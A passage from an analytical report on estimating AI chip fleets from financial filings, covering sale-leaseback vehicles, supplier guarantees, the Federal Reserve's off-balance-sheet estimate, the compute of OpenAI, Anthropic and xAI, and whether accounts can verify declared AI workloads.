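|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 per unit | 133,000 | 267,000 | 667,000 |
| $70,000 per unit | 114,000 | 229,000 | 571,000 |
| $45,000 per GPU, full system | 89,000 | 178,000 | 444,000 |
| $50,000 per GPU, full system | 80,000 | 160,000 | 400,000 |

An analyst who mistook Deutscher's lower figure for single GPUs would get about 286,000 H100e. The highest result in the table is more than twice that, although both are based on the same $8 billion and estimate of unit prices.

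The full-system prices are probably the better guide. A GB200 chip is little use outside its rack, so a lender would want the vehicle to own complete systems. However, the $8 billion could be the chips' book value rather than what Amazon paid. If the systems cost $45,000 per GPU and were one year into a five-year life, their book value would be $36,000 per GPU, and the deal would cover 222,000 GPUs. KSL says Amazon is still installing the chips, so most of them have probably lost little book value.

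Even the largest of these counts is modest for Amazon. Deutscher notes that Amazon agreed in August to buy 2 million more GPUs from Nvidia through 2028. The chips in the proposed deal would equal 8 to 13% of that order.

Deutscher expects the sale to take both the chips and the vehicle's debt off Amazon's balance sheet. That will happen only if Amazon doesn't consolidate the vehicle and the transfer counts as a sale. Under US accounting rules, the transfer doesn't count as a sale if the leaseback is a finance lease. In that case, Amazon would keep the chips on its books and record the $8 billion as a loan.

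A lease on new chips with a five-year life would have to be shorter than three years and nine months to stay under the 75% threshold for finance leases. After that, the vehicle's investors would depend on what the chips were worth near the end of their lives, unless Amazon renewed the lease or someone guaranteed the chips' value.

An operating lease would also put part of the cost back on Amazon's balance sheet. If Amazon agreed to pay $2.2 billion a year for three years, it would record a lease liability of about $6 billion at a 5% interest rate, and an asset of about the same size. Amazon would then report the chips on the line for operating leases, along with its rented warehouses and offices, instead of on the line for servers.

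### Guarantees by chip suppliers

A neocloud or AI developer with weak credit can borrow more cheaply if a stronger company promises to cover some of the lender's losses. Chip makers have a reason to make that promise because the loans pay for their chips. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report describes GPU makers guaranteeing the residual value of chips that borrowers pledge as collateral, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

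Suppose a neocloud buys 60,000 GPUs for $3 billion with borrowed money, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth $1.5 billion after three years. The neocloud then defaults, the lender sells the chips for $0.9 billion, and the chip maker pays the lender the $0.6 billion shortfall. There are still 60,000 GPUs, and the neocloud owned and ran them until the lender sold them.

*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles guarantee totals from company filings for dates near June 30, 2026. It lists $29 billion in guarantees for Broadcom and $3.5 billion for Nvidia. These totals don't separate the amounts covering rent, loans and the value of chips.

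Nvidia then gave a much larger guarantee on August 17, for a campus in Ohio that the energy company SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events" occur. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

Nvidia's guarantee covers a tenant's failure to pay, so the amount gives a rough idea of the size of the campus. If the $105 billion covers 20 years of building rent at $1.8 million per megawatt a year, the campus would have about 2.9 gigawatts of IT power. It would have less if the rent also pays for power plants, and more if the guarantee covers only part of the rent. This is an estimate of the capacity of buildings that OpenAI is due to rent. Nvidia doesn't hold the chips that will go into them, and most of those chips probably don't exist yet.

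Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that large cloud companies and chip makers held more than $100 billion of equity in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The recipients use the money to buy chips or computing from their investors. This may make a supplier's revenue less secure, but the supplier still delivers the chips.

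### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The same Federal Reserve report estimated that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had more than $3 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets. More than $1 trillion of this was leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion was take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

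Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value". It adds up payments over decades without discounting them and counts guarantees as if the companies had to pay them in full. The Federal Reserve warns that the total is not directly comparable with debt, which Barr expected to exceed $800 billion at the seven companies by the end of 2026.

The Federal Reserve didn't publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

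| Type of obligation | Amount | Share of total | Largest known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707.0 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
| Guarantees for others | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51.4 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

The rebuilt total is about $110 billion higher than the figure Cape Fear Advisors reads from the Federal Reserve's chart, mainly because the rebuilt total includes more leases. The difference is too small to change the overall conclusion. Adding Nvidia's August guarantee would raise the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

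Most of the $3 trillion is for buildings that landlords have yet to hand over and for goods and services that suppliers have yet to deliver. Very little of it is for hardware that companies secretly own. Nvidia's contracts are for parts and manufacturing capacity, and the resulting chips will go to its customers.

The main exception is cloud capacity. If a company has three years left on a contract for machines that are already running, the total can include the remaining payments. The machines belong to the cloud provider, though, and may already be in its accounts.

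Dividing the whole $3.18 trillion by $45,000 would give 71 million GPUs. At 2.5 H100e each, they would provide almost nine times the AI compute that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

The Federal Reserve was measuring how far losses could spread if AI developers and data center companies failed, so using a maximum was reasonable. Meta could owe both rent and a guarantee payment in the Louisiana venture, so its estimate of its maximum loss includes both. An analyst estimating hardware should count the buildings only once.

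### Whether "off the balance sheet" means invisible

*Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Nikkei study of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The study found that their off-balance-sheet obligations had grown about eightfold in four years and exceeded the $1.35 trillion they report outright. Stanciuc compares the five companies' arrangements to those of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but adds that the five companies' arrangements are legal. The analyst Gil Luria says that Enron's crime "wasn't having special purpose vehicles" but hiding them.

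Stanciuc places Nikkei's $1.65 trillion total in off-balance-sheet vehicles, but at the time the five companies had more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started, all disclosed in their notes. If Nikkei counted those leases, they made up most of its total, and "hiding" is a poor description of them.

An unconsolidated vehicle usually doesn't publish accounts. It often borrows from private lenders, or sells bonds to institutions under rules that don't require a public prospectus. The Federal Reserve estimated that public debt for advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion, but said that private lending made the full amount hard to measure. Barr warned that in a selloff "it is hard to know where risk resides". Outsiders will have more trouble locating the chips that secure this debt than a bank regulator has locating the debt.

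The easiest place to start is the financial-statement notes of the company that uses the chips. Alphabet reports $43.8 billion of "credit backstops we have provided to data center VIEs", which shows that such vehicles exist and roughly how much Alphabet could owe. Meta gives more detail, disclosing the lease term, rent and guaranteed value for one campus, but neither company gives a chip count.

Bond documents can be more precise, because investors want to know what secures the debt. The documents for a chip vehicle may list the equipment, and a published rating report may describe it. Even without a list, the size of the debt helps in estimating the number of chips. If Amazon's vehicle raised $7.2 billion from bonds and the remaining 10% of its funding from equity, it would have $8 billion to spend, enough for 160,000 to 178,000 GPUs at full-system prices.

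Investors' disclosures can also help identify these vehicles. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (listed funds that lend to businesses) hold the riskier debt from data center projects. US bond funds and business development companies publish lists of their investments, and insurers file theirs with state regulators. These lists can give a vehicle's name and the interest rate and repayment date of its debt. An analyst can then search for that name in a partner's accounts or a press release, such as Apollo's announcement about xAI.

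| Source | What it can recover | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| User's notes on leases and guarantees | Rent, lease term, largest possible loss | Chip model and number |
| User's property note and cash flow | Value of equipment it has sold | Whether the company still uses it |
| Bond documents and rating reports | Value of the assets, debt, sometimes an equipment list | Public access, for private deals |
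| Investors' lists of holdings | Vehicle's name, part of its debt, repayment date | What the vehicle owns |
| Partners' filings and announcements | Ownership, amount invested, sometimes chip model or megawatts | Later purchases and sales |
| Supplier revenue | All chips sold, including those in vehicles | Who uses them |

Supplier revenue is the best protection against leaving chips out of an estimate entirely. Nvidia has already recorded its sale of the chips in Amazon's plan, and a later sale from Amazon to a vehicle wouldn't change that revenue. If a vehicle buys directly from Nvidia, Nvidia's total also includes that purchase, but the chips may end up in the roughly one-quarter of Nvidia's compute for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown by owner.

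An estimate based on Amazon's accounts would be less reliable after a sale, because the original cost of its servers would fall by about $8 billion, just as if it had scrapped the ones it sold. The drop would be hard to notice, since Amazon's servers and networking equipment grew by about $59 billion in 2025. An analyst who did notice it might subtract 160,000 or more GPUs that were still running in the same buildings. Anyone who subtracts sale proceeds from capex would make the same mistake.

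An analyst could also make the opposite error and count the same chips twice, by crediting Amazon with all the GPUs it bought from Nvidia and then adding the chips listed in the vehicle's bond documents as a separate fleet. Counting by operator avoids this, because Amazon would be running the chips before and after the sale. A count by legal owner would have to move them from Amazon to the vehicle.

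Missing a vehicle matters more when the company using its chips is smaller. Amazon's $8 billion of chips would be under 5% of the $172.5 billion that its servers and networking equipment had cost by the end of 2025. The xAI vehicle's first purchase was 270,000 to 300,000 H100e, nearly half of the 620,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI was using at about that time.

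## Estimating the compute of privately held developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private at the end of 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI has estimated their compute. Without their accounts, Epoch used company statements about electrical power, press reports of cloud spending, a rival's memo and evidence from individual data centers. OpenAI is still private, but Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have since gone public, so researchers can check some of those estimates against their filings.

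### What the three developers have filed

Before selling shares to the US public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with audited accounts. It can submit drafts confidentially first. OpenAI had done so by June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026), so outsiders can't read the draft. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson (*OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

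SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and now reports every quarter. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives its AI business's third-quarter results. If 60 to 80% of the $16.44 billion went on AI systems at $45,000 to $50,000 per GPU, SpaceX bought 197,000 to 292,000 GPUs, or roughly 490,000 to 730,000 H100e. That quarter's purchases may have matched all the compute that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), also lists "nameplate compute", presumably the rated capacity of its hardware, among the measures it projects.

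Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, and its shares were due to begin trading on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The last two come from a November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

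| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Spending on property and equipment, first half of 2026 | $482 million |
| Leases signed but not started, June 30, 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion |
| Part of those obligations due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |

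The capex formula fails here. At $35,000 per TPU, $482 million would buy fewer than 14,000 chips, or about 32,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was already using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented.

The obligations are also hard to use because the filing's measures of them overlap, as Global Data Center Hub points out, so they can't simply be added. From the same original filing, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gets $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gets roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's commitments table also omits an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031. The expense line is a better starting point because it covers compute that Anthropic has already received.

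### Evidence in other companies' filings

A privately held developer's suppliers and landlords may be publicly traded. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. But Nvidia doesn't give a percentage, so this disclosure isn't enough to estimate a chip count.

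According to CoreWeave's filings, its second-largest customer provided 20% of its $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI is almost certain that this customer was OpenAI. Its share comes to $400 million a quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that amount would rent roughly 114,000 H100e around the clock, or 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's fleet a few months earlier.

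Landlords' filings mostly describe future capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts from the developer TeraWulf, which will deliver the space in 2027 and 2028. Cape Fear Advisors also reports that SB Energy, which is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, has a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to book only $1 billion as revenue within 24 months.

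Suppliers' securities filings omit some contracts. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any filing. An analyst who adds up suppliers' filings therefore gets a minimum and can't tell how far it is below the true total.

### OpenAI's compute from its power capacity

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI converts each year's added megawatts into chips separately, because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts and its older chips stay in use.

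| End of year | Power disclosed | Epoch AI's estimate | H100e per megawatt added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | 1,050 |

For 2025, Epoch AI starts with 1,900 megawatts and adjusts for rounding, errors in OpenAI's total and the chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The median result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

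As with CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that the new chips matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay for installation. It divides the added power among chip models according to how much each draws. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to the 1,500-watt chip. Epoch AI then converts these shares into H100e using each chip's power draw and rated speed.

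The model estimates about 1.5 Hopper chips for every newer Blackwell chip by the end of 2025. With 1.9 gigawatts of power, and ignoring a small number of older A100s, that ratio implies about 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells would use about half the power and provide 63% of the computing capacity. A longer delay between sale and installation would mean fewer Blackwells, and so less compute from the same amount of power.

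The 90% range for OpenAI's compute is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. The lower end partly reflects uncertainty about whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they measure IT power. If they measure facility power, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

### OpenAI's compute from its cloud bill

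The second method uses press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

H100e at year-end = yearly rate of spending at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Using the year's total in this formula underestimates a growing company's year-end fleet, because the total reflects the average fleet over the year. The error is larger when the fleet grows faster. If a rented fleet grows steadily from 100,000 H100e in January to 300,000 in December, dividing the year's bill by the price gives 200,000, a third less than the company has at the end of the year.

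Epoch AI therefore estimates OpenAI's annualized spending rate at the end of each year. If spending grew at a constant percentage rate through both years, the two annual totals imply rates of about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median of 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025 then implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. At that price, using the 2025 total of $16.3 billion instead would give only 1.09 million H100e.

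The two methods give estimates for 2025 that differ by 6%. This agreement supports the conversions more than the input figures, because OpenAI supplied the power figure and reports of its spending are probably based on its own financial documents. The spending estimate has a wider range than the power estimate, from 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (range 297,000 to 773,000), almost a third more than the 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) from the power method, though the ranges overlap. Rounding explains a little of the gap, because 0.6 gigawatts could be rounded from anything up to 0.65, which is 8% more.

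OpenAI's spending may also have grown mainly in late 2025, so that it started the year lower than constant growth implies. The 2024 estimates would match if OpenAI had been spending at a rate of $7.7 billion a year at the start of 2025, instead of $10.2 billion. But for the 2025 total to stay at $16.3 billion, spending would then have to rise more steeply, to a rate of nearly $30 billion a year by the end of 2025. The spending method would give about 2.0 million H100e for that date, which would open a gap of about 15% between the 2025 estimates.

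Price is a more promising explanation. The 2024 spending estimate implies about $2.30 per H100e-hour, and a price of $3.03 would lower the estimate to 384,000 H100e. H100s rented for around $3 an hour in 2023, so OpenAI may still have been paying that rate in 2024 under contracts it signed the year before. Epoch AI uses the power method for its main estimate in both years because OpenAI disclosed year-end power directly and the spending method needs more assumptions.

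### Anthropic's small bill and large power capacity

Anthropic had not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI based its estimate on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of what OpenAI spent.

OpenAI had a reason to understate its competitor Anthropic's capacity in the memo, but if it did, the true gap between power and spending would be even wider.

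Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for only a few months of it. It may pay less for computing because it uses many Amazon and Google chips. Its chips may do less work per watt, or the power and spending figures may not be comparable.

According to Anthropic's S-1, its compute expense in 2025 was 160% of its revenue. If revenue was $4.5 billion, the figure Epoch AI uses, the expense was about $7.2 billion. The reported $6.8 billion was therefore about right, and an error in it can't explain the gap.

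The filing also limits how much of the gap with OpenAI could be due to late growth. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13.2 billion a year. The first-quarter figure would include chips that came online in December and any added later, yet the annual rate is only 54% of OpenAI's estimated $24.5 billion at the end of 2025.

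Anthropic had an estimated three-quarters of OpenAI's power but 68% of its compute, because its chips delivered less compute per megawatt on average. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Anthropic's power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, and the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. At the average of about 865, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would supply 1.19 million H100e (90% range 842,000 to 1.72 million).

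Lower prices could account for the rest. Anthropic's first-quarter bill would cover 1.19 million H100e only if it paid no more than about $1.27 per H100e-hour. OpenAI's spending and its fleet size, as estimated from power, imply that it pays about $1.60. Anthropic could plausibly pay a fifth less, since it rents so many Trainium chips and TPUs. If it also paid $1.60, its first-quarter bill would cover about 940,000 H100e, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

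The memo may also have counted facility power. With 30% overhead, 1.4 gigawatts of facility power would provide about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power. That would be 57% of OpenAI's IT power, which is close to the spending ratio for early 2026.

Evidence from data centers makes a much smaller fleet unlikely. Amazon reportedly built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic as well. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

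The disagreement between power-based and spending-based estimates also affects Anthropic's apparent growth. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it used spending and got 209,000 H100e. Its estimates show nearly sixfold growth in 2025, but this compares a spending-based figure with a power-based one. Estimating both years from spending, with constant growth and a price of $1.60 in 2025, gives about 770,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and less than fourfold growth.

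### Anthropic's TPU order

Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips directly from the supplier, Broadcom, which looked like a move from renting compute toward owning it. Normally, a cloud company would buy such chips and rent them out by the hour. If the order covered 600,000 chips, it would equal 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The S-1 describes something between the two. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips and places them in dedicated data centers that other firms run for it. The first opened in 2026. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Almost none of the $21 billion appears in Anthropic's capex for the first half of the year.

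A special-purpose vehicle owns at least some of the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion under which the vehicle buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion. At $35,000 per chip, that would buy a million TPUs, or 2.3 million H100e. It is unclear whether these TPUs include the chips in the $21 billion order.

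Anthropic may still come close to being an owner in accounting terms. Its leases of Broadcom equipment run for five years, more than 75% of a six-year chip life, so they would probably count as finance leases. Once the leases began, the depreciation method would work even for a developer that buys very little hardware.

Cash payments would be a poor measure of how many of these chips Anthropic uses. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes finance Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic could therefore be using many TPUs before it has paid much for them.

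For the ordinary rented fleet, the expense line gives a more recent estimate than Epoch AI's. The second-quarter expense was $5.6 billion, or $22.4 billion a year, which would rent 1.6 million H100e at $1.60 an hour or 2.0 million at $1.27. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 would rent 5.0 million to 6.4 million at the same prices. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which is 5 million to 6 million H100e at 1,000 per megawatt. The match is encouraging, but some of the $70.7 billion may pay for power and buildings. GPU rents also rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would reduce how much computing the money buys.

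### Counting xAI's chips by site

Epoch AI could estimate xAI's compute more directly. At the end of 2025, most of it was in two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI ran the sites and used the machines itself, so counting the machines also measured the compute xAI could use there.

Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had about 550,000 H100e. xAI reportedly also had smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole company is 615,000, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. The top of that range is 14% above the median, compared with 25% for OpenAI. A site count also avoids having to determine who legally owns the GPUs, since it includes those that a separate vehicle bought and leased to xAI.

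xAI's accounts would have been less useful even if it had published them, because its capex would have mixed GPUs with the cost of building the sites. Counting by site works badly for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rented chips are in many data centers alongside those of other customers.

SpaceX has since begun renting compute to other companies. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) describes reported deals with both Anthropic and Google. A site count still measures the compute SpaceX operates, but no longer the compute its own AI lab uses. Attributing all of Colossus to SpaceXAI and the rented share to Anthropic would count at least 300,000 H100e twice.

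It is hard to tell from SpaceX's accounts how much of its compute Anthropic rents. According to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, SpaceX's S-1 disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. If that paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, more than three times what OpenAI seems to pay. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that payment would rent 1.07 million H100e, about twice what Colossus 1 and 2 together held at the end of 2025. Anthropic must therefore be paying a large premium, renting much of Colossus 2, or both.

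The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Forlini values all of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, and estimating a chip count from that sum would assume that neither company ends them early.

### Models served through a partner's cloud

Epoch AI's totals include the machines that cloud companies use to serve Claude models, but not those that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. This choice changes the total by about 10% for Anthropic and by up to 25% for OpenAI.

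Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of Claude sales made through them. Epoch AI reasons that this was 20 to 40% of what customers paid, because the clouds receive about half of the gross margin. Those sales would then total $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of revenue from running models. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, Epoch AI concludes that serving these customers used about a tenth of the total.

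That conclusion depends on a sales figure near the bottom of the range. If sales were $1.8 billion, the machines could account for almost a fifth of Anthropic's compute. More recent data suggest a smaller share. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If clouds still handled a quarter of that work, their portion made up less than 9% of the bill.

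For OpenAI, Microsoft's machines could add as much as about 25%, or 435,000 H100e, bringing the total for the end of 2025 to nearly 2.2 million. Epoch AI mentioned 50% as an upper limit in May. An uncorrected comparison, which counts partners' machines for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, puts Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI's compute. The figure is 55% if both totals include those machines and about 61% if both exclude them.

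The same difference caused confusion over revenue in October 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, but a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Cape Fear Advisors explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable. An estimate of OpenAI's chips based on the $70 billion figure would have included machines that Microsoft pays for and controls.

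OpenAI's accounts would now show even less about the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Until 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of Microsoft's revenue from selling those models, so an outsider who knew that figure could have multiplied it by five to estimate the total revenue. Under terms agreed in April 2026, OpenAI receives no share. Even if OpenAI publishes a prospectus in 2027, this computing may appear only in Microsoft's accounts, among the rest of its cloud business.

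## Whether financial statements can confirm declared AI workloads

Checking a developer's declaration against its hardware comes down to one subtraction:

unexplained computation = possible computation − declared computation

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version of this called compute accounting. A data center operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. That version starts from the operator's internal records. Starting from published accounts instead depends on five premises:

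1. Every large block of chips leaves a payment in someone's accounts.
2. An outsider can follow the payment to whoever controls the chips.
3. Dollars convert to computation within a known margin.
4. Declarations use the same units and dates as the hardware estimate.
5. The unexplained remainder is smaller than the activity the overseer is worried about.

### Whether every block of chips leaves a payment

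This premise is the safest of the five. At $45,000 each, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.5 billion, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators. So several suppliers will have booked revenue from a large batch of chips before the final buyer pays for it. Even smuggled chips usually involve a payment, because the smuggler has to buy them from someone who bought them from Nvidia.

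However, outsiders may not be able to read the accounts that contain the payment. Many neoclouds are private, and governments don't publish company-style accounts for their computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies held about 80% of the AI supercomputer capacity in its dataset in 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. The premise is therefore stronger for domestic rules on listed companies than for a treaty, where a government might be the one concealing information.

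### Whether the payment leads to whoever controls the chips

Smuggling is the clearest case in which sales records fail to identify who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in violation of US export controls in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute. Sellers booked revenue for these chips, but the recorded buyers were not the final users.

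The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100e, and allows for undetected cases. If investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be about 1.1 million. Epoch AI then reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. The range is wide because neither method measures the detection rate.

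Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how accurate purchase records can still mislead. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at its sites. An analyst who divided $4.6 billion by $35,000 per GPU would have estimated 131,000 GPUs, which is close to the number imported but about 50% more than Nvidia counted.

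The gap doesn't prove that the other 50,000 GPUs went to China. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners who may have ties to China.

Legal arrangements also let one company pay for chips that another uses. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally permit. Chips held through special-purpose vehicles can appear in accounts that the user never publishes. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no full breakdown by owner.

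Identifying a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location either. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner but have found facilities housing only 15% of the total. They call these units chips, although Epoch AI's total of about 20 million is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

Tracing spending to identify who controls AI compute works well for a listed company that runs its own data centers, but much less well for anyone who rents or buys compute through intermediaries.

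### Whether dollars convert to computation

The margin of error is known for only some companies. Estimates based on spending and on power gave similar GPU counts for CoreWeave in 2025, but the high estimate for one quarter of Alphabet's spending was more than three times the low one.

Even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of hardware. Ten percent of Google's roughly 5 million H100e is 500,000, nearly as much as SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The larger the company, the more precise the conversion has to be to rule out a hidden project of a given size.

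Spending figures can also be used to estimate only computing capacity, whereas a declaration lists the work done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that training runs commonly achieve about 50% of the theoretical maximum.

Suppose a developer with 2 million H100e honestly reports that its chips averaged 40% of their rated capacity, but the overseer thinks 50% was possible. The difference is 10% of rated capacity, or as much work as 400,000 H100e would do at 50%. The overseer can't tell from the accounts whether the developer was inefficient or left workloads out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could assume an efficiency that is achievable in practice and help the developer reach it, but that requires engineers with access to the machines.

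### Whether units and dates match

The term "H100-equivalent" can mean different things in different documents. Epoch AI bases its unit on 8-bit speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The two definitions give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit.

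The estimate and the declaration disagree for the older V100, because Epoch AI has to compare the V100's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A fleet of 100,000 V100s would count as about 6,300 H100 equivalents (H100e) in the estimate and 12,600 in the declaration.

The count of operations has the same problem. The draft treaty counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a training run of 10²⁷ 8-bit operations would count as 10²⁷. A developer that treated each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would declare 5 × 10²⁶ for the same run.

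The delay between sale and use can cause larger errors. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. An overseer who compared sales with declared use would find no declared use for 4 million to 8 million H100e, because that hardware was not yet running.

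This premise is the easiest to fix because the overseer can set the reporting rules. A declaration could list chip models, the precision of each job, and the date each block of machines entered service. The accounts would still follow each company's financial year.

### How much computation the remainder could hide

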